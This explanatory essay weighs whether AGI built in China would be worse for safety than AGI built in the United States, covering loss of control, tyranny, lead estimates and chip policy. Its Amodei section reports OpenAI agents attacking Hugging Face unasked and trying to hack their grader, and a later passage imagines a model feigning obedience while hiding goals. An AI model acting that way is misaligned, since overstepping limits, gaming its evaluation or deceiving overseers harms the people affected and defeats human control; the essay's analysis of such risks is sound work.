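# Would AGI Developed in China Be Worse for Safety Than AGI Developed in the United States?

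## What is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. American politicians and executives often argue that the United States has to build it first, because AGI from China would be worse for the world.

The argument influences policy. Donald Trump has claimed that regulating AI could let China eclipse America, according to the Associated Press, in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could verify a Chinese promise to do so. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks putting the American lead at six to nine months and concluding that "every month counts".

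People also use a Chinese threat to argue for limits on the export of advanced chips. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, wants the whole industry to slow down. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so he wants the lead kept large, partly for the time it would buy for safety. Anthropic has argued that closing the loopholes in chip controls, and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, starts from the same rivalry and wants to sell China more chips, so that Chinese developers go on depending on American technology. (As 80,000 Hours remarks, this also suits his business.)

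The argument "if we don't build it, China will" combines two claims. The first is that a Chinese developer would reach AGI first if American developers slowed down, and the second is that this would be worse than an American developer reaching it first. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian disputes the first claim because she thinks Americans keep mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A Chinese AGI could still be worse even if she is right about China's progress, and China catching up might matter less than people suppose even if it is about to happen.

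### Control, command and use

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction and treats malicious use as a separate kind of risk. Discussions of "safe" AI can easily blur this distinction. Alignment does not guarantee that the intended goals are good, and an aligned system will help an owner who wants to rule for life.

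So "worse for safety" covers at least three questions:

1. Which country's project is more likely to lose control of its AI?
2. If the AI stays under control, who commands it?
3. What would those people do with it?

Someone could believe that American developers are more likely to lose control of AGI because they are ahead and under heavy commercial pressure. She could also believe that a controllable Chinese AGI would answer to fewer people, and that those people would share its wealth more evenly than American shareholders would. These beliefs are consistent, but they don't yet settle which AGI she should prefer.

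A hypothetical example shows how the risks of losing control and of tyranny combine. Suppose someone puts the chance of losing control at 20 percent for an American project and 10 percent for a Chinese one. If control holds, she puts the chance of a lasting tyranny at 10 percent for the American project and 30 percent for the Chinese one. Her total chance of disaster is then 20 + (80 × 0.10) = 28 percent for the American project and 10 + (90 × 0.30) = 37 percent for the Chinese one. She should prefer the American project, even though she thinks it is more likely to lose control. If she raised her American figure for loss of control above 30 percent and kept the other figures the same, she should prefer the Chinese project.

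People who don't specify what they are comparing end up arguing about different things. For example, two readers made claims that could both be true in the comments under *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post by Tomás B. (2025) about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the US government (USG). One worried that censorship in China would hide accidents and reckless decisions from the world. The other expected China to distribute the wealth from AGI more fairly.

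### What "Chinese AGI" and "American AGI" might be

"AGI developed in China" and "AGI developed in the United States" can each refer to three arrangements. A private company might build AGI and decide for itself what to do with it. A company might build it while the state directs some of its choices, such as which chips it buys, what its models may say or whom it serves. Or a government might run the project itself, as the United States ran the Manhattan Project. The arrangement affects all three questions because it determines who hears about a problem, who can order a halt and who gives the system its instructions.

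State direction of companies is a matter of degree, and both countries have some. The Chinese government has told Chinese companies to hold off buying a particular Nvidia chip, and the US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad.

Writers often compare different kinds of institutions in the two countries without noticing. Amodei, in a sentence that Qian quotes, measures the lead that "US companies" have over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", which compares companies with a ruling party. Some of the difference readers see may therefore be between companies and governments in general, rather than between the United States and China. A fair comparison would be between companies in both countries, or between government projects in both.

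The last of these may be the one that matters, because many people expect both governments to take charge as AGI gets close. A commenter under Tomás B.'s post compared AGI to the nuclear bomb, arguing that if a private company had invented the bomb, it would have had no say in how anyone used it. He granted that a takeover would be harder in the United States than in China, but thought it naive to assume that the US government couldn't manage one.

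The expectation rests on more than the analogy. Governments already treat the strongest models as a security matter. In September 2026 the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as possible weapons against Chinese infrastructure, the Associated Press reported. Governments also have a motive to pool their country's chips in a single project, because doing so could change the size of the lead, or even who holds it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that both countries spread their advanced chips over many companies and uses. It put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent.

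This is still a forecast. As of late 2026, companies build the leading models in both countries, and a government could get much of what it wants by directing those companies without owning a project.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The leading US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China's field is wider and changes more often. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese developers include large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (which makes the GLM models).

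Most of the Chinese companies publish their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The big American developers mostly keep theirs closed. As the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that has released the weights can no longer monitor users, withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. If a company released an AGI this way, nobody would have sole command of it.

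The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so people use how far open models lag behind closed ones as a proxy for how far China lags behind the United States. The proxy is rough because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones.

The estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to reach American scores. It has used the same index to measure the gap between open and closed models, and its *Open-weight models* adds a separate index for hacking ability. AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and with simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human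 expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 across several fields.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average since 2023 (lowest 4, highest 14) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
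| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, on a model of June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on the short tasks and one nearly seven months old on the simulated networks. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in 2025, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. The American models that GLM-5.2 matched also came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two April 2026 releases that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported.

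Developers rate their own models more favorably. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the older of which was only two months old.

The true lag may be longer than the table suggests, because all these estimates use models' release dates. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (ChinaTalk) argues that American companies often hold their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It adds a personal estimate of about two months to the American lead to account for this. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may grow to as much as nine months under tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying.

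Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at a much smaller 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. The top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese one 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would pick the American model about 56 times in 100. These votes show what people like in a chatbot, but they are much weaker evidence of which country is nearer to AGI.

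The gap in chips is far wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies make up part of the shortfall with American chips, which they buy legally, smuggle in or rent in data centres abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggling had supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, with a range equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

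The gap is even wider between the top developers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times the computing power of the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the institute's work, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs recover roughly half of that lead through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

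Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. Making up six and a half months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips. ChinaTalk admits that there is little evidence for the distillation estimate, but if it is roughly right, China's position depends a good deal on having American models to follow.

Spending and revenue also suggest an American lead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major players. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures are second-hand, and the private totals are a poor guide to China, where government funds also pay for AI. Epoch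 AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

On these numbers, an American company is more likely to build AGI first. A Chinese project would get there first only if American development slowed for a long time, someone stole model weights, China pooled its chips, or a discovery made chips matter less.

### The party-state, the companies and the people

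"China" in these debates can mean the party-state (the Communist Party together with the government, courts and security bodies that it directs), the companies that train the models, or the country's 1.4 billion people. These groups want different things. For example, in January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the country's own chip industry. The companies still needed chips and, according to 80,000 Hours, bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards made for gaming and design, which are just under the American export limits.

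So applying evidence about one of the three to the others requires an argument. A Chinese model's refusal to discuss a political subject is evidence about the censorship rules its developer works under, but very weak evidence about what the engineers believe. A company's safety policy shows what its managers have promised, but officials might overrule them. A survey of Chinese citizens describes people who do not choose their national leaders in competitive elections and may have no say over an AGI. Their values could still influence it in other ways, such as through the staff who train it or the text it learns from, but that influence would have to be shown.

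The same goes for the United States. Trump resists regulation, while Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks for a slowdown, and American voters did not choose Amodei. A commenter under Tomás B.'s post pointed out that another reader was comparing the values of the American people with the conduct of China's leaders. The commenter wanted to compare leaders with leaders, and he found it much harder to say which country's were better.

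## The case that a Chinese lead would be worse

People who fear a Chinese lead in AI usually argue that the Communist Party could use AGI to make its rule permanent, and perhaps to extend it abroad. Others think a Chinese project would be more likely to lose control of its AI, whatever the party intended. A few people who think about the very long run believe that life under the party might be comfortable but that humanity would stop making moral progress. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

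### From a lead in AI to permanent rule

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the political argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, to follow soon after AGI. He thinks it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

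His model for this is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would create a gap as wide as the one between the two sides in the Gulf War. He thinks even nuclear weapons wouldn't protect the weaker side, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

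Researchers currently measure the lead at well under a year, though. By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead would equal only about five years of progress in military technology. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be decisive if AI systems improved themselves very quickly, because one country might then have superhuman systems while the other had roughly human-level ones. So for a lead of the present size, his argument depends on that rapid self-improvement.

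Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), makes a similar argument with less certainty. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by which he means millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would hold against it, partly because surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without there ever being a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. He also worries that the leading country could use its AI to build better AI and keep extending its lead.

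A dictator could also use this power at home. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei warned that AI could make repressive governments extremely hard to overthrow. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel those people are willing to be. AI would remove this restraint. Aschenbrenner describes robot soldiers and police who obey a single leader, and AI systems that check every citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detectors. Dictatorships have always ended eventually, but he thinks this one might not. An outcome in which one set of rulers or values becomes permanent, or nearly so, is called lock-in.

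The argument applies especially to China because its citizens cannot vote the party out. Mitchell Porter, commenting on Tomás B.'s post, replied that if a Chinese leader becomes an unpopular dictator, the masses will force the party back on course. He connected this to the mandate of heaven, the old idea that people may justly revolt against an oppressive ruler. But robot police and total surveillance would prevent a mass revolt. Another commenter, Jackson Wagner, pointed out that Americans will have a few chances to change direction radically before anyone settles the long-term future, whereas the Chinese might have none.

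Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a society that can experiment and correct its mistakes. He prefers democracies for this reason, and not just because "our values are better". On this view, permanent party rule would be dangerous even if the leaders meant well, because nobody could make them change a policy that turned out badly.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed in order by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He ranks the party first because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, which it has already used to repress the Uyghurs. He says he is not hostile to China and thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

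Amodei puts democracies second because AI could also help their governments get around the safeguards that protect citizens. Soldiers and officials can refuse to turn on the public, but a handful of people might be able to run a drone army without them. He would therefore ban democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he wants strict oversight of autonomous weapons.

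### How to keep a lead and still slow down

Both men also want a lead because it would leave more time for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks an American project might have to stop for six months in the middle of rapid self-improvement to make sure its systems were under control. With a two-year lead it could do this, but with a two-month lead it would probably race ahead. He doesn't expect a treaty to help while the race is close, since either side could win by secretly breaking the agreement.

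In January 2026, Amodei still called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped. He thought democracies could slow down only slightly, by denying China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and using the extra lead to build AI more carefully. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes this kind of strategy, says in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei calls it the "entente".

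By September he wanted much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says two developments changed his mind: AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

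He proposes three steps. First, every leading company should give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democracies should then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because of the threat from China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

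Amodei's rule gives him less time than he wants for alignment work. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but the American lead is shorter than that, so he asks for both a slowdown and tougher measures against China in the same essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that these measures include better protection against the theft of models. They also include curbs on chips and copying, which Anthropic thinks could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and a lead of that length would cover the time Amodei wants.

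ChinaTalk suggests that slowing down might shrink the American lead less than Amodei's rule implies. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to save energy. If American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead somewhat. But each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so American labs could give up a good deal of computing power and lose less of their lead than people expect.

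A Chinese AGI that arrived a year after an American one could still make the Communist Party's rule permanent in China, unless someone prevented it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ on how to use a decisive lead. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of superintelligence, and the United States would share the peaceful benefits and stay out of China's affairs. The deal could prevent a Chinese conquest, but it would leave 1.4 billion people under whatever rule the party chose.

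Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop but finds the case against China too vague. He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to produce drones. Aschenbrenner answers part of this with his account of robot factories, but he assumes the lead would last long enough to build them.

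Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, as soon as he turns to China, that AI might escape control. This is unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that if they got past those risks they could dominate democracies militarily. Amodei's claim about American care is weaker. He admits in the same essay that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he needs a reason to think Chinese developers would do worse.

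### Secrecy, checks and safety research

In April 2025, two commenters under Tomás B.'s post gave reasons to think a Chinese lead would be worse. One of them, Erich Grunewald, worried that censorship would hide accidents. Every developer can learn about a danger from an early accident, but only if they hear of it. Grunewald conceded that the United States had kept the Manhattan Project secret, but he gave more weight to a recent case, China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID.

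Another reader, ProgramCrafter, answered that leading labs publish little wherever they are, so the two countries are "equally opaque". This is a fair point about what companies choose to publish, but Grunewald was also thinking of what journalists and other outsiders could find out against a company's wishes. A lack of reported accidents in China would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that there were none or that the authorities had covered them up.

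Grunewald also argued that the United States has more checks on power. Voters, courts, the press and nonprofits could push for regulation, or for responsible decisions in a government project. They might also stop someone from using an early AGI to seize power, so this point supports the political argument too.

He then questioned how people frame the choice. A more realistic choice is between a Chinese AGI that arrives 6 to 12 months after the American one and one that arrives 3 to 6 months after it, since hardly anyone gets to choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. Someone could accept the whole case against China and still think that a particular policy achieves little, because it moves the arrival of Chinese AGI by only a few months. How much those months matter depends again on how quickly AI improves itself.

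Jackson Wagner thought that people went too quickly to the question of which country's leaders were more righteous. Before asking what leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence, he wanted to know whether their country's labs were likely to produce one. He asked four questions about China:

1. Where are its equivalents of the American and British government institutes for AI safety, and of independent groups such as METR, which evaluates dangerous abilities?
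2. Which prominent Chinese scientists have warned in public that AI could threaten humanity's existence, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have?
3. Has any Chinese lab published a detailed plan for handling more dangerous models, or explained how it would align superintelligence?
4. Have employees of Chinese labs resigned over safety, or resisted military work as some Google and Microsoft employees did?

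Wagner expected discouraging answers. He thought engineers with no plan for aligning superintelligence were less likely to align it, and that officials who saw AI only as a tool for economic and military growth would make worse decisions when something unprecedented happened. He granted that the United States also left a lot to be desired.

Porter liked these questions because they were about the people and institutions that produce Chinese AI rather than general cultural differences. He replied by citing a May 2024 report in which Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI. That is evidence of research, but Wagner had asked mainly about institutions, company plans and people willing to object.

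Another reason to expect China to be less careful if it led would apply to any country that came from behind. The United States is ahead now, so if China overtook it, China's lead would probably be small, and both countries would be racing with little time for safety work. But China might have overtaken the United States by merging its developers into one state project, which would at least end the race among Chinese developers.

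### Comfortable lives and lost moral progress

One utilitarian, who judges a future by how well the beings in it live, made the argument from moral progress on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Unlike many critics of the party, the writer expects average welfare in a future under its rule to be fairly high.

They call today's persecution of minorities deeply tragic, but think it would count for little in a future with trillions of inhabitants, nearly all of them culturally Han Chinese. Repression might ease, because a government nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from protest. Superintelligence might also make central planning work well enough to avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation. The writer is unsure about the hope for more freedom. Authoritarian governments have rarely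 relaxed control even when secure, and free speech that can't change anything may not be worth much.

They still prefer an American lead because they think the best possible future would look very different from the present. Over the past few centuries, people have come to care about the interests of more groups, including peasants, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals and future generations. The writer has the impression that most of these changes began in the West. If there is a moral truth left to discover, it will probably seem strange to us, and a society that allows strange ideas has a better chance of finding it. Even if there is no such truth, they think open debate among people with different values would lead to a future that more people would endorse.

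The stakes depend on how much better the best future would be than a good one. Suppose it would be worth 1,000 times as much as a comfortable future. A free society with only a 1 percent chance of reaching the best future, and which otherwise achieved nothing of value, would still be worth ten times the comfortable future on average. Someone who rejects multiplying value by probability in this way, or who thinks a comfortable future is already close to the best, has much less reason to worry.

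The writer also admits that American factory farming is awful, and puts little weight on Americans giving much more to charity. The writer blames China's political system rather than its culture, because they think Taiwan, which shares much of that culture, does far better than the mainland at pluralism and at changing its moral ideas.

One reader replied that they might slightly prefer a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, despite their family's history with it, although they thought both futures incredibly risky. They argued that the West has more utilitarians but also more people who believe that some behaviour, and even some thoughts, deserve eternal punishment. They added that Western government might not survive AGI, and that small groups could break away with enormous computing power, or settle in space, and live by their own rules. A free society produces terrible ideas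 as well as good ones, so the original argument for pluralism depends on the better ideas tending to win, or on the worst ones never getting the power to do much harm.

### If China or the United States changed

If China became a liberal democracy before anyone built AGI, the political argument would be much weaker. Voters could remove leaders who misused AI, and Amodei would no longer have a reason to consider China more dangerous than other democracies. Grunewald's worries about secrecy and missing checks would also fade, as would most of the argument from moral progress, since its author thinks Taiwan has already overcome the problem. Wagner's questions would remain, because a democracy can neglect safety research as easily as a dictatorship can. But China could address them without political reform, by founding institutes and requiring its labs to publish safety plans.

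If the United States became less free, the political argument would weaken and could even become an argument against an American lead, because the leading country would have the first chance to lock in its rulers. Amodei already sees safeguards eroding in some democracies. Another commenter under Tomás B.'s post, sanyer, argues that AGI itself could finish eroding them, because whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country, including the institutions meant to restrain them. The moral-progress argument would also fail if American pluralism did. An American advantage in safety research might last a while longer, although researchers who can't safely criticise their employer or government are less likely to warn of dangers.

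## The case that a Chinese lead would be no worse, or safer

The Communist Party's determination to stay in power might also make it careful with AI. The party tolerates no rivals, and an AI it couldn't control could become one, so it has a strong reason not to build such a system.

### A party that wants brakes

Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at UC San Diego, studies the Chinese elite. In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, he said that party leaders consider the brakes on AI just as important as AI itself. He based this partly on a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, who oversees technology and cybersecurity and sits on the party's seven-member top committee. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but can't go all out until it knows what the brakes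 are.

Shih thinks the party is very afraid that someone abroad or in its own ranks will use AI to take its power. He therefore expects it to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, ready to "put their foot on the brake". He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has a person or team who can pull the plug. He doesn't claim to have seen one there, but infers it because every major Chinese internet company has one.

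Patel asked what would make them pull the plug. Shih's example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, faster than the censors could contain it. He was mostly worried about people using AI against the party. He mentioned that a hostile person might do something that made AGI "take off", which is closer to a loss of control, but he didn't discuss an AI that deceives its operators or resists being switched off. He didn't claim that the world would be safer if China led.

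Patel objected that Xi Jinping had met DeepSeek's founder and urged industry to speed up. Shih agreed that the party would spend heavily on AI and help DeepSeek find chips, and said Xi "wants to win" the technological competition with the United States. The brakes Shih describes are for emergencies, so China could have them and still develop AI as fast as possible.

In June 2026 an essayist from a country allied with the United States extended Shih's argument. The essayist had always accepted that American labs must win, but Shih made them doubt it. They thought a government as attached to power as China's would see Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as an invasion threat. By this reasoning, the more self-interested you think the party is, the more you can trust it to stop a rogue AI.

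This argument is much stronger if AGI is very hard to control. The person in the earlier example puts the chance of tyranny, if control holds, at 10 percent for an American project and 30 percent for a Chinese one. If she raises her estimate of the chance of losing control from 20 to 80 percent for the American project and from 10 to 70 percent for the Chinese one, her total chance of disaster becomes 80 + (20 × 0.10) = 82 percent for the American project and 70 + (30 × 0.30) = 79 percent for the Chinese one. China's advantage on control is still ten points, but its project is now slightly safer overall, because the owners can impose tyranny only if they keep control, and she now thinks they probably won't.

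The essayist needs a reason to believe in that ten-point advantage. They concede that American labs are more careful about safety, so the advantage would have to come from the Chinese government being more willing to intervene. But they also concede that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable rogue AI.

Official statements are weak evidence of this readiness. When DMMF, a user of an effective altruism forum, asked why everyone assumed that China would build AGI if the West stopped, one person replied that China might be a "better steward of our global safety". They cited Xi's talk of a "community of common destiny" and Chinese films in which China saves humanity. Someone who had spent almost a decade in China answered that restraint was "completely costless" for a country nowhere near deploying anything significant. Chinese models are now only about half a year behind, so real restraint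 would require a significant sacrifice. The essayist looked for cases in which Beijing had made such a sacrifice.

### Chips and jobs

Their first example was Beijing's reluctance to accept Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington lifted its ban. A country that is behind and cares only about winning should take every good chip it can get. If this was restraint, it came from the government and not from Chinese companies, which had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*.

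In January 2026 Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200 chips by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But by May Nvidia still hadn't delivered any, and Chinese firms had pulled back from buying after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, dates the first deliveries to August and adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November awaiting import approval.

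The essayist was right about Beijing's reluctance, but it has explanations unrelated to fear of AI. Beijing wants its own chip industry to grow, and has discussed making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips before they may import foreign ones. It also reportedly worries that the H200s contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they pass through American territory so that Washington can collect a 25 percent cut.

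The way Beijing rations the chips also suggests that it isn't trying to slow AI down. According to a July report cited by AsiaOne, officials said companies could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for running them. A government afraid of powerful AI would have more reason to restrict training, which is how developers make models more capable. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

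The essayist considered whether Beijing expects a long race, in which having its own chips will matter more than a quick gain now. This seems the most likely explanation, and it would still count against the idea that China is sprinting toward AGI at any cost. But if the plan works, American export controls will lose much of their power to slow China.

The second example was a court ruling. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* describes the case of Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for a technology company in Hangzhou and earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. When AI took over his work, the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan, and fired him when he refused it. The court ruled in April 2026 that the firing was unlawful. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as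 a relocation or merger, but the court decided that replacing a worker with AI didn't qualify. A Beijing arbitration panel had reached a similar decision about a map data collector, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI and couldn't make its employee bear the risk.

The essayist called such rulings a "functional brake" on the revenue of AI companies, because an employer who has to keep paying the worker saves less by buying the AI. They added that China would benefit from the investment these rulings might discourage. The highest estimate they found for Chinese government funding of AI in 2025 was $56 billion. Private investment brings the total to about $68 billion, less than a quarter of what private investors alone put into AI in the United States.

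This is only a weak constraint, though. Thubron points out in *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers simply because AI* that companies can still reorganise around AI if they negotiate, retrain people and offer them reasonable new jobs.

The policy has since spread from the courts to the central government. In October the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines with 18 tasks, including creating a way to assess AI's risks to employment, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Officials are supposed to limit the pace and scale of AI in labour-intensive industries, Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports. Many of the measures for companies are voluntary. According to Rai's *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026), the guidelines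 "encourage" companies to warn workers in advance and give them an "unemployment buffer period" in which to retrain or find other work.

Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, thinks this is an important change. She says China used to let technology advance first and leave the job market to adapt, but now wants to coordinate the two from the research stage onward, according to China Daily comments relayed in El Balad's *تقرير صيني*. But the government still wants more AI. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) lists job creation through AI among the guidelines' aims, and Xinhua reports that China expects more than 90 percent penetration of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2030.

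The labour measures fit Shih's picture of the party better than the chip policy does, because the party would fear the unrest that mass unemployment could cause. But it can protect workers without slowing the development of AGI, since a lab could train a dangerous system without dismissing anybody.

### What a fearful government would want from AI

A commenter on the essay asked why the party wouldn't use AI to enforce loyalty, since it might do this better than people. The essayist admitted to being "a little hand-wavey" on the point and agreed that China would use AI in awful ways.

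A party afraid of losing power could easily want both to stop any AI it couldn't control and to use obedient AI to watch everyone else. This could still help with safety, because officials who want AI that never disobeys have a reason to fund research on making it obey. In that case, the party's fear would reduce the risk of losing control of AI but increase the risk of tyranny.

However, political obedience is a poor test of whether an AI is under control. A model could repeat the party line perfectly while hiding other goals. The people Shih describes would be watching for forbidden material spreading, and this model wouldn't produce any. Their power to shut it down would be as useful as in a political emergency, but they would need another reason to use it.

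The demand for loyal AI could also make a loss of control more dangerous. If AI ran the police, the cameras and the drones, an AI that stopped obeying would have the means to use force. But Shih thinks officials are so afraid of subversive content that they would want a person to check all content, however well the AI was trained, which suggests they would be slow to hand over politically sensitive work. Even so, they might abandon that caution in a crisis if they trusted the machines more than their own soldiers.

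China's response to COVID is the best evidence that the party can stop something valuable when it feels threatened. The government accepted enormous harm to its economy and people to keep the virus out. Patel called the policy reckless, but Shih considered it conservative because Xi kept the lockdowns going for longer than necessary. A government capable of this could probably also shut down its data centres.

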